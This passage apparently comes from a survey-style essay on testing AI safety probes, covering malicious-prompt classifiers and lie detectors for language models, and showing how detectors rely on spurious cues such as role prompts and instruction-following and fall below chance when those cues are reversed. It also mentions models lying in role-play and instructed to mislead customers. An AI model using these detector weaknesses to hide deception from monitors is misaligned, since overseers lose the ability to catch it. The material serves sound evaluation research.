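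AUROC doesn't depend on a cut-off, but it can't be calculated for a dataset with only one class. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) address this by comparing each of the nine datasets that contain malicious prompts, out of 13 in total, with the same pool of benign prompts. This makes the nine AUROCs comparable, but if the benign pool is easy, all nine will be too high. The spread between them shows how much performance varies with the source of the malicious prompts, not with the source of the benign ones.

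They used this measure to test whether adding a short instruction after the user's message makes the probe more accurate. An instruction to classify the message raised the average AUROC on new datasets by up to about four points. An instruction to read the message carefully hardly changed the average for the Llama model, because gains on other datasets largely offset a drop from 0.83 to 0.63 on one dataset.

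Each of the 17 accuracies also comes from a different probe, whereas a company would use one probe trained on all the datasets. As with the clinical models, the scores are a fair guide to that final probe only if leaving out one dataset changes the fit very little. In a related probe, the rankings of the feature weights before and after leaving out a dataset had an average correlation of 0.89, but in one case the correlation was only 0.64. Leaving out the largest dataset removes a seventh of all the prompts.

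Fomin found that 10.5% of prompts were exact duplicates across datasets, all of them benign. If a prompt is in two datasets, holding out one leaves the copy in the probe's training data. The 94% accuracy on benign sources is therefore probably a little too high.

### Lie detectors and roles

A lie detector judges a model's own answers rather than the prompts it receives. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), by von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, contains 8,916 answers from three language models. Each model answered 1,486 yes-or-no questions twice, once as an ordinary assistant and once as someone who rejects the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The researchers count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant.

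The researchers tested eight probes from earlier work, one of them in two versions. On the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, most of the probes had AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94. But every false answer followed a prompt that assigned a strange role, and every true one followed the ordinary prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the role. The researchers removed this cue by putting true and false answers after the same role prompt. One probe's AUROC then fell from 0.862 to 0.438 and another's from 0.901 to 0.328, which means both tended to rank lies as more honest than true answers.

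To find out why, von Klinski and colleagues built three small test sets, each of which reverses one suspected cue.

- **Likelihood.** A language model usually finds true answers more probable than false ones. Here it first sees a game that rewards wrong answers, so it comes to expect another wrong one. In all 100 pairs of answers the lie is more probable.
- **Persona belief.** The prompt describes a character who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 is 13, and says that the reply may agree or disagree. The true answer contradicts the character's belief.
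- **Instruction compliance.** The prompt asks for the answer to a sum in square brackets. The true answer is in round brackets and the false one in square brackets, so the lie follows the instruction.

The table gives AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B for six of the earlier probes and a new one that the researchers built.

| Training data of the probe | Same role for both answers | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
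|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| True facts after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Characters with a reason to lie | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies in the same conversation | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
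| Replies to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

On this model, every earlier probe scored below 0.5 on at least one of the three tests. Scores were lowest on the compliance test, where eight of the nine probe versions scored between 0.03 and 0.39. A large training set did not prevent low scores, since the probe that scored 0.032 was trained on almost 130,000 replies, by far the most of any probe.

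### Why three built settings found what wider testing could miss

Suppose a probe's honesty score rises by a when an answer is true and by b when it follows instructions, with some noise. In a dataset where the true answers follow instructions and the false ones don't, true answers score a + b higher on average. In a reversed dataset, where only the false answers follow instructions, true answers score a − b higher. A tester can learn only the sum from datasets of the first kind, however many they collect. One reversed dataset shows whether b is larger than a, because the AUROC falls below 0.5 if it is.

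In most ordinary datasets, honest answers also tend to be probable and to follow the prompt, because developers train language models to be honest. In the role-play data, when each answer followed its own prompt, the true answer was the more probable one in 83% of pairs. If one natural dataset in a hundred reversed a cue completely, a tester who drew datasets at random would need 299 of them for a 95% chance of finding a reversed one. The researchers already suspected the cue, so they only had to write a few hundred examples.

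The tests don't measure how often users will encounter such a reversal. The compliance test consists of sums with the wrong brackets, which nobody expects a deployed lie detector to be used on. Instructed lies are a more serious possibility, because a company could tell its model to mislead customers.

Von Klinski and colleagues started with the probe in the table's first row and added training questions where the prompt orders the model to give the wrong answer. The true answer in those examples is disobedient and improbable, so the new probe had already trained on two of the three reversals. Its perfect scores are therefore weaker evidence of transfer than its AUROC of 0.976 when both answers have the same role, because it never trained on those roles. A version without any new topics scored 0.975, so the gain seems to come from the reversed examples.

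The new probe's gain over the first-row probe was larger on Gemma 3 27B, where AUROC rose from 0.668 to 0.900 with the same role for both answers. But another earlier probe reached 0.934 there, and the new probe scored only 0.693 when the model played a wizard from the Harry Potter books. The 15 roles share a format, and one automated pipeline helped write the questions for all of them, so they count as fewer than 15 independent settings.

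A probe can also pass all three tests and still rely on another cue. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.990 on each test, but 0.171 when both answers followed the same role prompt. The researchers conclude that there are probably further cues they haven't identified. They chose the three tests to check for three suspected cues, so passing them is evidence about those cues only.

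### The case for narrow detectors

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, doubt that one detector can cover every kind of deception. They trained 2,000 probes by showing a model true facts after a pair of prompts, one asking for honesty and one for dishonesty. They varied the prompt pair, the facts, the layer of the model and the parts of the text the probe used. The prompt pair explained 71% of the variation in scores, and the choice of facts explained only 2.5%. The scores came from 50 examples from each of three datasets, so this result may not hold for other kinds of deception.

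Selected probes on Gemma 2 9B, tested with a standard prompt pair, had an average AUROC of 0.689 across ten datasets, with a range of 0.374 to 0.984. The standard deviation was 0.165, so the 95% prediction interval for another dataset runs from 0.30 to above 1. Even this interval assumes that the ten datasets are independent, but five of them come from one benchmark, MASK.

Choosing the probe with the best average score on the three validation sets raised the mean to 0.721. Choosing the best probe separately for each dataset, from a group with prompts written for particular types of deception, raised it to 0.797. The second figure is too optimistic as a forecast because the researchers chose each probe using the same data they scored it on. When they split a dataset in half, the same probe came first on both halves 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. So the best probe for a dataset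 is fairly stable, but finding it requires labelled cases from that dataset.

A developer would prefer to choose a probe based on a description of the threat. To test whether this works, Natarajan and colleagues generated artificial datasets for 16 types of deception, such as evasion and forgery. The probe written for each type beat the standard probe on 12 of the 16 datasets but ranked in the top three on only eight. Knowing the type seems to help, although less than the 0.797 suggests.

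In statistical terms, they advise narrowing the deployment population to cases of concealment. If scores vary less among these cases than among all kinds of deception, fewer test settings will give a useful forecast. But the tester then needs several independent datasets of concealment, and the results won't show how well the detector works on a model that deceives in some other way.

### Whether a low score means a spurious cue

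A detector can also score badly because the new dataset defines deception differently. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, for example, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) trained five probes on Llama-3.1-8B, using true facts that followed a prompt describing the assistant as either honest or deceptive. The probes' AUROCs were between 0.948 and 1.000 on held-out facts, but between 0.57 and 0.72 on two other datasets pooled together.

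The best score was 0.992 on AI Liar but 0.706 on Roleplaying, which largely determines the pooled figure because it supplies 742 of the 796 examples. In AI Liar, as in the training data, the honest and deceptive answers are word for word the same, and only the situation makes one of them a lie. In Roleplaying, the situation is the same and the answers differ. A probe that had learned to recognise deceptive situations would do well on AI Liar and badly on Roleplaying, even if it did not rely on accidental differences in formatting.

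This explanation is plausible but not the only one. Bajwa and Poesio point out that an earlier probe on a 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.964 on Roleplaying, and they suggest that larger models represent truth more clearly. If so, the low score comes partly from the model's size rather than from the definition. The two datasets differ in length, wording and source as well as in the kind of deception, so comparing scores on them can't establish the cause.

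The same reply can be made to the role-play results. If a model playing a conspiracy theorist says that the Moon landing was real, it contradicts its character. A probe that treats this statement as the lie has arguably learned to define lying relative to the character, and would score below 0.5 by the researchers' definition. Similarly, when a model played a company spokesperson, Natarajan and colleagues' standard probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive, perhaps because the role called for a lie.

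The reply is much weaker for the compliance test. Under any ordinary idea of deception, putting "13" in the wrong brackets does not make it a less honest answer to 7 + 6 than "11". No sensible definition of a malicious prompt includes a question about baking bread. In these tests the researchers changed the suspected cue and kept the meaning of the label clear, so a low score is good evidence that the detector relied on the cue.

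Most comparisons between datasets change both the text and the definition of the label, so a low score could come from a mismatch in definitions or a problem in the detector. The difference may not matter to a hospital or company deciding whether to use the detector, because it fails either way. It does matter to the developer, who should describe the detector more narrowly if the definitions differ and retrain it with reversed examples if the problem is in the detector. Developers could check by relabeling a sample of the new dataset with the definition used in training. If the score recovers, the definitions differed, and if it stays low, the problem is in the detector.
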